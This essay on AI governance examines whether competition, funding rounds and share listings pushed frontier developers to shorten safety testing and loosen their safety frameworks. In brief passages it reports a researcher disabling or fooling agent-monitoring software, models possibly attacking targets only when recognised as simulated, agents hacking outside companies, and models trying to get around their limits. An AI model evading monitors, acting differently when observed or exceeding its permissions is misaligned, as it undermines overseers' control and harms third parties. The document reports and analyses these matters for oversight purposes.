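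The risk of early testing is that the model changes afterward. OpenAI maintained in 2025 that the versions of o3 it had tested were "basically identical" to the final one, while a former technical employee called testing earlier versions bad practice. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes a substantial gap in ability between the early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that the UK AI Security Institute first tested and the final one. Early testing justifies a short final check only if somebody confirms that the earlier results still hold.

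Staged release can be used for testing if the company waits to see what early users find. With GPT-4o, OpenAI held back some audio and video features while safety work continued. With Astra, OpenAI planned only days between the first stage and wider access, which left little time to learn from early users. The UK institute was still investigating whether Astra's attacks on simulated outside targets depended on the model identifying the targets as simulated.

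The evidence for competitive pressure is strongest for GPT-4o, whose launch date was set before the tests, and for o3, where insiders named the rivals, and weaker for Astra. Competition and the other explanations can work together, since a company in a hurry has more reason to automate its tests or start them early. If the new methods find as many faults as the old ones, competition has made testing faster without making it worse. Companies have sometimes held a model back after bad test results, so a short schedule doesn't always mean managers ignore the findings.

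Companies rarely publish enough to show whether competition has shortened safety testing. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that outsiders could check. Publishing the start and end dates of each set of tests, along with the version tested, would be an easy improvement. Outsiders would learn more about competition from the date on which managers chose the launch day, but companies have less reason to disclose it.

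Some evaluators have begun to get longer access. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly describe the conditions and limits of their work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

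## Do funding rounds and share listings change what companies do?

Investors, like rivals, can give a company reasons to hurry. Frontier developers pay for computing power long before the models they train with it earn anything, so most of them have to keep raising money. Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's listing papers that the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026, still had $131 billion of it and had a positive cash flow in the first half of the year. But it had also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, which would come to $80 billion a year even if spread over ten years. Wang, Hu and Vinn (2026), in *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, put its annualised revenue at just over $65 billion at the end of July. The company therefore has to grow fast, raise more money or both.

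### How investors can affect a release

Some investors pay in instalments that depend on milestones. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a guide for investors, reports that Amazon's commitment of up to $33 billion to Anthropic includes such instalments. If a milestone is a sales target, delaying a model by a month could delay a payment. A technical or legal milestone might have no effect on release dates.

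Even without milestones, a company's share price depends on how fast investors expect the company to grow. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, valued the company at $1.5 trillion in November. That is about 23 times its annualised revenue in July, so most of the value depends on future sales. A few weak months cost such a company little by themselves, but much more if investors take them as a sign that customers are leaving for good.

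Staff often own shares too, and before a listing they can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale. In November 2023, investors were about to buy shares from OpenAI employees at a valuation of about $86 billion when the company's non-profit board dismissed Altman, which put the sale at risk. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him, and he was back within five days. Many employees may have acted out of loyalty or because they thought the board was wrong, but those who owned shares also had money at stake.

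A listing adds disclosure duties, which can slow a company down. Anthropic had to publish its registration statement, known as an S-1, at least 15 days before its managers began presenting the offer to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious known problem out of its registration statement. An accident with a new model just before the sale might also force the company to amend the statement and postpone the listing. Managers preparing a listing therefore have reason to release a strong new model but avoid a risky one.

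### Haste when investors are rational

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), the economist Jeremy Stein showed that managers may sacrifice long-term value even when investors are rational and expect them to do so. Haste is therefore not necessarily the fault of investors who are impatient or don't understand the business. Stein was writing about companies in general.

A simplified version of his model shows why. Suppose managers can bring forward b million dollars of profit from later years, for example by skipping maintenance. This reduces later profit by b + b²/20 million, so the company loses b²/20 million overall. Investors see only the reported profit. High profit this year is usually a sign of high profit in future, so each extra dollar of it raises the company's market value by $3. The managers give a weight w to today's market value and 1 − w to the company's true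 long-term value. They bring profit forward until one more dollar would gain them nothing, which happens when

3w = (1 − w) × b ÷ 10

If w is 25 per cent, the managers bring forward $10 million and destroy $5 million of value. Investors can work this out, so they subtract $10 million from the reported profit before they value the company, and nobody overpays. But the managers can't simply stop. If they reported the honest figure, investors would still subtract $10 million from it, and the market value would fall by $30 million. The result depends heavily on the weight:

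| Weight on today's market value | Profit brought forward | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.6 million | $0.1 million |
| 10% | $3.3 million | $0.6 million |
| 25% | $10 million | $5 million |
| 50% | $30 million | $45 million |

Investors in an AI company may care more about growth than about this year's profit, and the equivalent of skipped maintenance could be a shorter safety test whose consequences appear only later. In the model, investors expect managers to take the shortcut but can't observe how far they went, so managers who hold back get no credit for it. If companies published how long they tested each AI system, investors could value a company less if it had rushed, at least for the risks that would fall on the company itself. They would have less reason to do so for risks to everyone else.

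The weight also differs from person to person. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, about 5.4 per cent of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At a price 10 per cent lower, Anthropic would have had to sell 6 per cent to raise the same amount. An owner who meant to keep every share therefore had a fairly small stake in the listing price, equivalent to a weight of about 5 per cent in the model. An employee who planned to sell half of their shares as soon as possible had a much larger stake. Whether a coming listing makes a company hurry depends on which of these people decide the release date.

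Managers also say they would make such sacrifices. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of 401 financial executives. About 78 per cent would give up some long-term value to keep earnings smooth, though most of these would give up only a small amount, and 2 per cent of the whole sample would give up a large amount. To meet an earnings target, 80 per cent would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 per cent would delay a new project even if this meant losing some value. The survey recorded what executives said they would do, not what they did. The answers also came mainly from companies that had to report quarterly earnings, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to do when it made the decisions of September 2026.

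### OpenAI's restructuring

The clearest case of investors influencing a major decision at a frontier developer concerns OpenAI's legal structure rather than a model. OpenAI began as a non-profit and in 2019 added a profit-making arm, which it controlled and which capped investors' returns. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to an ordinary profit-making structure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline.

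With $20 billion at stake, the deadline is a good explanation of why OpenAI finished the restructuring in 2025. OpenAI had argued since 2019 that its mission would take more capital than a non-profit could raise, so long-term strategy also helps explain the direction of the change, though not why it happened that year.

OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, would have ended the non-profit's control. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and SoftBank still paid in full. So the investors needed a structure that let them earn an ordinary return, but they would accept a non-profit in charge of the board.

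### Who can overrule the investors?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty might lead some investors to value Anthropic's shares less. Ortutay found that Anthropic's listing papers leave it "wiggle room" in pursuing its purpose. The law in Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, also leaves some, because only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue directors over how they balance purpose and returns. The duty protects directors if they choose caution, but the public can't use it to sue them for choosing speed.

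Both companies have therefore given a separate body power over the board. At OpenAI it is the OpenAI Foundation, the successor to the original non-profit. The Foundation appoints every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions (Fortune, 2026). Fried, who wrote a paper on such bodies, told Fortune that the directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". Altman selected the current board, and nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so most of them would have to overrule a decision they had helped to make. The Foundation also received about a quarter of the company's shares in the restructuring, so it can give more to charity if OpenAI's value rises.

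Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, describes a group of experts who gain the power over time to elect a majority of the board. According to Augment, the five trustees have no financial interest in the company. Kingston, a business ethics professor, says Trust-appointed directors became a majority in April 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan.

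Mowshowitz reads the listing papers as saying that the founders, who hold a special class of share, and the employees can together overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. A recent choice of trustee supports this view. Anthropic announced that the new member was Ben Bernanke, an economist who used to chair the US Federal Reserve.

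OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, but staff and investors had the dismissal reversed within days. Fried believes that the guardians' attempts to increase safety have on balance reduced it. Since the restructuring, there has been no well-documented case of the Foundation or the Trust stopping a release that managers wanted. They may still have influence, because managers who expect a veto may drop a plan before anyone votes on it. But boards rarely publish their discussions, so without a documented case outsiders can't verify that influence.

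### Anthropic before its listing

In September 2026 Anthropic had an upcoming share listing and a successful new rival to its models, and its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic submits a confidential draft of its listing papers |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay on slowing down |
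| 18 September | Reuters reports that Anthropic is considering a new model |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its listing papers publicly |
| 18 November | Anthropic sets the share price at $83 |
| 19 November | Trading begins |

Wang and colleagues reported for Reuters, citing three sources, that Anthropic was considering releasing a model before its listing to counter Astra's momentum. Some investors had begun to doubt Anthropic's lead in selling AI to businesses. Astra had about 13 per cent of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with about 8 per cent for Claude Fable. This comparison understates Anthropic's position because it leaves out the company's other models. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, users had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the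 first time in over two and a half years.

One source said Anthropic was still evaluating the safety of its next model. Others said the company was debating internally how to balance spending on new models against profitability, which investors cared about more as interest rates rose.

Opus 5.5 came out four days later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it the company's first release since the call to slow down, so it was almost certainly the model under discussion. Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives its price as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a fifth less than its predecessor, Opus 5. It matched Fable 5.1 on most work and cost 60 per cent less, though Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 only three weeks earlier.

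The sources' account is good evidence that managers had Astra in mind when they discussed the release. The price supports this, because a company without serious rivals would have little reason to undercut its own flagship so soon, when many customers would switch to the cheaper product. It is harder to tell how much the listing mattered. Potential shareholders were worried because business customers were trying Astra. Even if Anthropic had never planned to list, it would have wanted to keep those customers, and a cheaper model would have helped.

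The release date wasn't unusual for Anthropic. When Opus 5 launched, The Next Web noted that the company had released four models in roughly eight weeks, so a gap of three weeks was, if anything, long. The release also came too late to do much for the figures investors would see, because only nine days of the third quarter remained on 22 September and the accounts in the October filing stopped at the end of June. If Anthropic released the model to impress investors, it was relying on reviews, benchmark results and customers' reactions over the following weeks.

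The safety tests may have lasted longer than the four days between the report and the release, because the source did not say whether the evaluation had just begun or was nearly over. Anthropic says that outside evaluators, including METR, tested the model before release, and that it had the best results of any model so far on Anthropic's main alignment test. Reuters reports that the company found Opus 5.5 to be 85 per cent less likely than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 to try to get around the limits set for it. These results don't show that the tests were long enough, but they make it less likely that managers knowingly released a worse-behaved model.

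Whether the release contradicted Amodei's essay depends on how much it advanced the frontier. Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as equal to Fable 5.1 on most tasks, which suggests that it offered existing abilities at a lower price. But the company also called Opus 5.5 "the new leading model", and *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports some of the highest scores of any Anthropic model. Either way, the release broke no commitment, because Amodei had not promised that Anthropic would slow down alone.

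The listing came later than first planned. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier plan to begin marketing the shares in mid-October at the earliest, and two of their sources said Anthropic might wait until after the elections of 3 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, so under the 15-day rule marketing could not begin before 10 November. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. The price was above the range Anthropic had expected, the offering was the largest in history, and the shares opened at $111.50, 34 per cent above the offer price.

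### OpenAI puts off its listing

Altman told Fortune on 11 September that OpenAI would not list in 2026, saying that "given everything happening with safety", this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that OpenAI felt no pressure to list and had put up with its complicated structure so it could make decisions not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

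Safety can't be the original reason for the delay, because the plan to list in 2027 came first. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, traces that plan back to June. The reported reason then was that Altman had turned down an earlier listing at a lower price and was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Ma adds that the fall in SpaceX's shares soon after its listing was a top consideration. Before that, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner.

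Safety concerns may still have turned a likely delay into a firm one. In June OpenAI was only leaning towards listing in 2027, and by September its agents had hacked outside companies, which it would have had to explain to investors. But a company that expects a better price next year gives up little by waiting, so the postponement doesn't show that OpenAI would sacrifice money for safety. It would show this if markets recovered, investors offered the $1 trillion and OpenAI still refused to list because its safety work was unfinished.

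The postponement is also a decision about shares rather than models. OpenAI had released Astra eight days before the interview, when its listing was already likely to be at least four months away. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 when its listing was expected within weeks. Two companies are too few for a firm comparison, but OpenAI evidently didn't need an imminent listing to release a powerful model.

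### Can a rich company afford to wait?

Strong revenue should make it easier to delay a model, and Anthropic's was strong in late 2026. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If holding back Opus 5.5 for a month had cost a tenth of a month's revenue, the loss would have been $560 million, less than half a per cent of the company's cash. The argument that start-ups hurry to avoid running out of money doesn't fit a company in this position. Some investors told Wang and colleagues that they weren't worried about Astra, because large companies take a long time to change suppliers and the investors expected the lead to pass back and forth with each new generation of models.

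Anthropic's founders also had less to fear from shareholders than most managers do. Mowshowitz thinks their special shares will let them largely run the company indefinitely, so investors who dislike a delay can sell their shares but can't easily replace the founders who ordered it.

Long-term investors are a less reliable source of patience, because they can plan to hold shares for years and still want the price to rise soon. Amazon and Google have held large stakes in Anthropic for years, but both also sell it computing power, so they gain when it grows quickly. They also report results every quarter. According to Augment, Fortune found that about half of both companies' recent profit gains from AI came from raising the recorded value of their Anthropic shares.

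A company with enough money to wait doesn't necessarily want to. Google was making large profits from advertising when it hurried to release Bard in response to ChatGPT. Anthropic's plan commits it to so much computing power that even a well-funded company has to keep growing to pay for it. These commitments are part of a long-term strategy, but they create pressure to sell more every year.

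## Why did companies rewrite their safety promises?

A company that has to sell more every year may find it harder to keep a promise to stop. Anthropic made such a promise in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. OpenAI and Google have also rewritten safety promises. These changes are in one way easier to study than launch dates, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

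### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) built its policy on a scale of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level paired a set of abilities with the precautions they required. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

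The central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's ability to build models outran its ability to take the right precautions. The procedure had four steps:

1. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold, and also every three months.
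2. The tests would give a warning before the model became dangerous, with a safety margin of about sixfold in effective compute.
3. If a test gave a warning and the precautions for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
4. If the warning was sound, training would not resume until the company had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the danger threshold, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

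The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This was sensible, since a company that would go bankrupt during a pause is unlikely to begin one.

The 2023 text made almost no allowance for rivals. Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments. In a footnote, the company said that when it judged how much danger a model added to the world, it would not count the dangers of other companies' language models as part of the existing danger, because that could start a "race to the bottom".

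### From a footnote to a new policy

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) made the exception for rivals much wider. It kept the pause but added a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

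Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its existing Level 3 precautions whatever its rivals did. Stricter precautions, such as security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing a model, became industry recommendations that Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone.

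Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with two kinds of document. Every three to six months, it would publish a Risk Report on its public models and its more dangerous internal ones, explaining why it believed the benefits justified the risks. It would also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it described as "not hard commitments". If the company partly justified going ahead by citing the dangers of rivals' models, it would have to compare its precautions with its rivals' and report what it had done to seek regulation. If that argument was a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve the Risk Report.

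An appendix on competitors still commits Anthropic to act in three situations. Two concern "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
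- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor has a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay anything.

These conditions leave out many situations. Suppose two rivals are close behind Anthropic, one careful and the other careless. The appendix requires no delay, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are careful. It also requires no delay if Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are. In a crowded and secretive industry, one of these situations is likely most of the time.

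| Situation | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions for a dangerous model aren't ready | Pause | Use equivalent stopgaps, or else pause | Explain the decision in a Risk Report |
| A rival close to Anthropic is careless | Pause anyway, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Pause | Pause | Delay until it can argue that the risk is contained or the lead has gone |

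*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research institute in London, describes the change as a new starting point. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if others were careless. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Both policies make its safeguards depend on its rivals, but when Anthropic is unsure what they are doing, the new policy favours going ahead rather than caution.

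### Anthropic's reasons

In a post published with version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Second, the US federal government had turned from safety towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to take the precautions for later levels. The research institute RAND had described its own highest standard of security as "currently not possible".

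The policy document also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund report another reason, which Holden Karnofsky, the lead on version 3.0, explained at length. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because admitting it would have triggered very expensive precautions or even a pause. Its safety assessments could therefore become misleading.

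These reasons don't all support the same change. Unclear tests don't by themselves justify dropping a pause. Anthropic had already dealt with that problem in May 2025, when it applied the Level 3 precautions without proof that the model needed them. Impossible requirements are a better reason to drop a pause, because a company that can't meet a standard alone has to change the standard or stop indefinitely. Whether it should stop depends on the argument about collective action.

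METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made that argument long before the rewrite, warning that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It appeared a week after Anthropic's first policy, which METR had helped to design under its former name, ARC Evals. METR suggested an exception that would let a company carry on if the risks from others were unacceptably high and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own development was no longer safe.

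So the reasoning was on record from the start, but Anthropic chose a far narrower exception for its first policy. It adopted the broader argument in the October 2024 footnote, 16 months before version 3.0. The idea therefore can't have originated with an event in early 2026, though such an event could still explain why Anthropic acted on it then. Competitive pressure may also have played a role, since competition was already strong in 2024.

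METR had also proposed a more demanding exception than the one Anthropic adopted. A company using METR's exception would have to announce an emergency. Under version 3.0, going ahead while rivals are careless is an ordinary decision that requires extra documentation, although Anthropic promises to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when its models pose significant risks.

### Was it competition?

The competitive explanation is that Anthropic dropped the pause because it would have lost customers, investors and staff by stopping. In the company's own account, it also changed the policy because it feared falling behind its rivals, but it was afraid of losing influence over AI safety rather than money.

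Both accounts also predict that Anthropic would keep the precautions it could manage and give up those that might halt its work, whether it was protecting its revenue or its ability to do safety research. Anthropic did both. Williams and Freund stress that the company lowered none of its existing precautions, and Anthropic says it was able to introduce the Level 3 ones at a reasonable cost.

Version 3.0 omits Anthropic's promise to plan its finances for a pause. By October 2026, the company's commitments to buy computing power would have made a long pause extremely expensive. Together, these facts suggest that Anthropic no longer expected to stop for long, but they don't show why.

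The two accounts differ more on regulation. If the problem is collective action, Anthropic should want rules that bind every company, including itself. In March 2026, Williams and Freund wrote that it was doing less to get such rules than its own argument required. Amodei's November proposal for a law that would limit the pace of progress is much closer to what the argument requires. The proposal supports the company's account only a little, because proposing a law is much easier than obeying one.

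A smaller revision fits the short-term explanation better. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the Level 3 precautions. The Level 3 security standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing the model.

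Anthropic argued that few employees were capable of such a theft, and that the main danger was many people getting unguarded access to the model, which was more likely to happen through a trick for bypassing its safeguards than through theft. Both points are reasonable, and preparing to meet a standard for the first time may well reveal that part of it is badly drafted. But the company narrowed the requirement just before it had to meet it. If its explanation is true, we should expect to find the same argument about insiders in internal documents from well before May.

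### Had the company described the promise as binding?

Critics of version 3.0 complained that Anthropic had made the old promise sound firmer than it was. Williams and Freund largely agree with the reasons for the change, but they think the company gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it.

The documents support this charge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, was still introduced as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The exception for rivals was in a footnote. In October 2023 an Anthropic employee had defended such policies in a post titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. Readers who saw only the policy's introduction and the post's title would have expected the company to pause if the conditions arose.

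From the first version of the policy, Anthropic's board could change it after consulting the Trust, as long as the company published the change before it took effect. But in the 2023 text, the company wrote that most updates would be "incremental", such as a new safety level or a modified test, and reserved substantial loosening for emergencies. The 2024 footnote did not cover the rewrite either. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in response to a particular careless rival, and the company did not claim in February 2026 that such a rival had made the rewrite necessary.

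Anthropic therefore had the power to make the change, but people who relied on the promise had little reason to expect it. This doesn't show why Anthropic rewrote the promise, since a company can oversell a promise and later drop it for good reasons. But it affects how much weight outsiders should give to the company's next promise. Williams and Freund think Anthropic can rebuild trust only by doing what the new policy requires.

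Their first reaction was rather negative, but they still came to prefer the rewrite to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and obeyed it, the company might have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise and relied on the footnote, it would have had an incentive to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. They also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused. Anyone who shared that doubt would see less loss in dropping the promise, but anyone who had believed the promise would see the rewrite as removing the policy's main protection.

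### Stricter and looser at once

Looking only at the lost pause would make the history of the policy seem like a steady retreat. The change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, gives a more mixed picture:

| Version | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Regular full tests every six months instead of three |
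| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports that cover dangerous internal models | No general promise to pause |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers | None |
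| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose where it has cut text from a public report | Only 200 employees, not all regular staff, must get the uncut report |

Some revisions can't be sorted this way. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations that the appendix doesn't cover, a statement of intent that the company described as mostly a clarification. Version 3.3 made the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons stricter by lowering the potential damage required from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level. But it also loosened the threshold by requiring that a model be able to replace one of the world's few leading specialists, when previously the model only had to give significant help to a team with expert support.

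Since February 2026, Anthropic's clearly stricter changes have concerned reporting and outside review rather than what it may build. This is consistent with its claim that it wants promises it can keep. It is also consistent with competitive pressure, since publishing a report usually sets a company back less than delaying a model. The change in version 3.2 is harder to explain by competition, because a review that the Trust demands could embarrass the company and has no obvious commercial benefit.

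### How one company's choice becomes another's excuse

Other companies, like Anthropic, made their safeguards depend on their rivals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), another GovAI study, examined the safety frameworks of thirteen organisations. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to the risk a model adds beyond that of competitors' models. Anthropic published its broad exception in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their versions in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April.

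Unlike the first version from 2023, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the "High" or "Critical" level of danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. These conditions are considerably stricter than those in Anthropic's footnote.

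If OpenAI ever used the clause, both kinds of explanation would be partly right. A rival's launch would prompt the decision, and OpenAI would justify it with a clause it had adopted in advance. An observer would then have to ask why OpenAI adopted the clause and whether OpenAI had met its conditions.

The case for such clauses is that strong safeguards achieve little if dangerous users can go elsewhere, so much depends on whether they do. Suppose four companies each receive 1,000 requests for help with a weapon and block 99 per cent of them, so that 40 get through. One company then weakens its safeguards and blocks only 80 per cent. If nobody changes supplier, 230 requests get through. If the other three respond by cutting their own safeguards to 81 per cent, the total rises to 770, even though each can truthfully say it is still more careful than the first.

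Suppose instead that everyone with bad intentions has already moved to the weakest company. Then 800 of the 4,000 requests get through whatever the other three companies do, so those companies add no danger by cutting their safeguards. OpenAI's clause would permit the cut in this case but not in the first. To apply the clause properly, OpenAI would have to know which case it was in.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues doubt that companies can know this. Attackers may not realise which model is the weakest, may find it harder to use, or may do more damage by combining two models. Companies also struggle to assess a competitor's abilities and safeguards from outside. Anthropic wasn't even sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for Level 3. A company may also be too quick to judge a rival careless if that judgment would save it money.

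The argument is weaker still for harms that don't depend on an attacker's choice of model. Bad health advice does more damage as more people receive it, however bad the advice from other chatbots may be. Separate chances of losing control of an AI system also add up. If each of six companies independently runs a 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9 per cent

Each company has added less than one percentage point and could call its contribution small. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues warn of both this gradual build-up and a sudden race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. They note that no airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

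In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it might adopt some of its precautions only if others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but kept the option of lower security for a model no more capable than publicly available models with weaker protection. The revision made the policy somewhat stricter, though more in wording than in substance.

OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework in August 2026, when it paused parts of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports the company's explanation that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. That is a good reason to revise it, but OpenAI also had a valuable model that might have reached the framework's highest level of danger, and a looser rule would have made that model easier to release. One can separate these motives by asking whether the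 old rules would have allowed the release of Astra on 3 September with the same safeguards. If so, OpenAI did not need to change the framework to release the model.

### Google's pledge on weapons

The pledge not to work on weapons that Google removed was about the use of AI rather than the safety of a model. Google published it in June 2018, after a few months of pressure from thousands of employees who protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google kept the pledge for almost seven years, which suggests that it became more than a quick concession, but its origin makes it a doubtful example of long-term strategy.

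Google said it made the change because democracies should lead in AI. That reason would be more convincing if the company had turned down profitable military work that did nothing for the security of democracies.

### Do the rewritten policies still bind?

A policy can bind a company through the law, through people with power over its managers, or through the embarrassment of breaking a public promise. California's SB 53 forbids false statements about compliance with a safety framework, but Anthropic meets its duties under the law partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It may therefore be able to change the Responsible Scaling Policy without changing what it has promised the state. The board and the Trust have some power over the policy, but in ordinary cases the chief executive and one senior officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to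 go ahead. Much of the policy's force therefore depends on the public embarrassment Anthropic would face for breaking it.

The first serious test of the new policy came in November 2026 and concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses the threshold for such AI if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also does so if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, provided automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the acceleration seems likely to continue. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

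In July, Anthropic had also settled a doubtful case in its own favour. It decided that if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, this would not cross the threshold, however much the tools contributed. The decision makes some sense because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it also means that a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without triggering any new duties.

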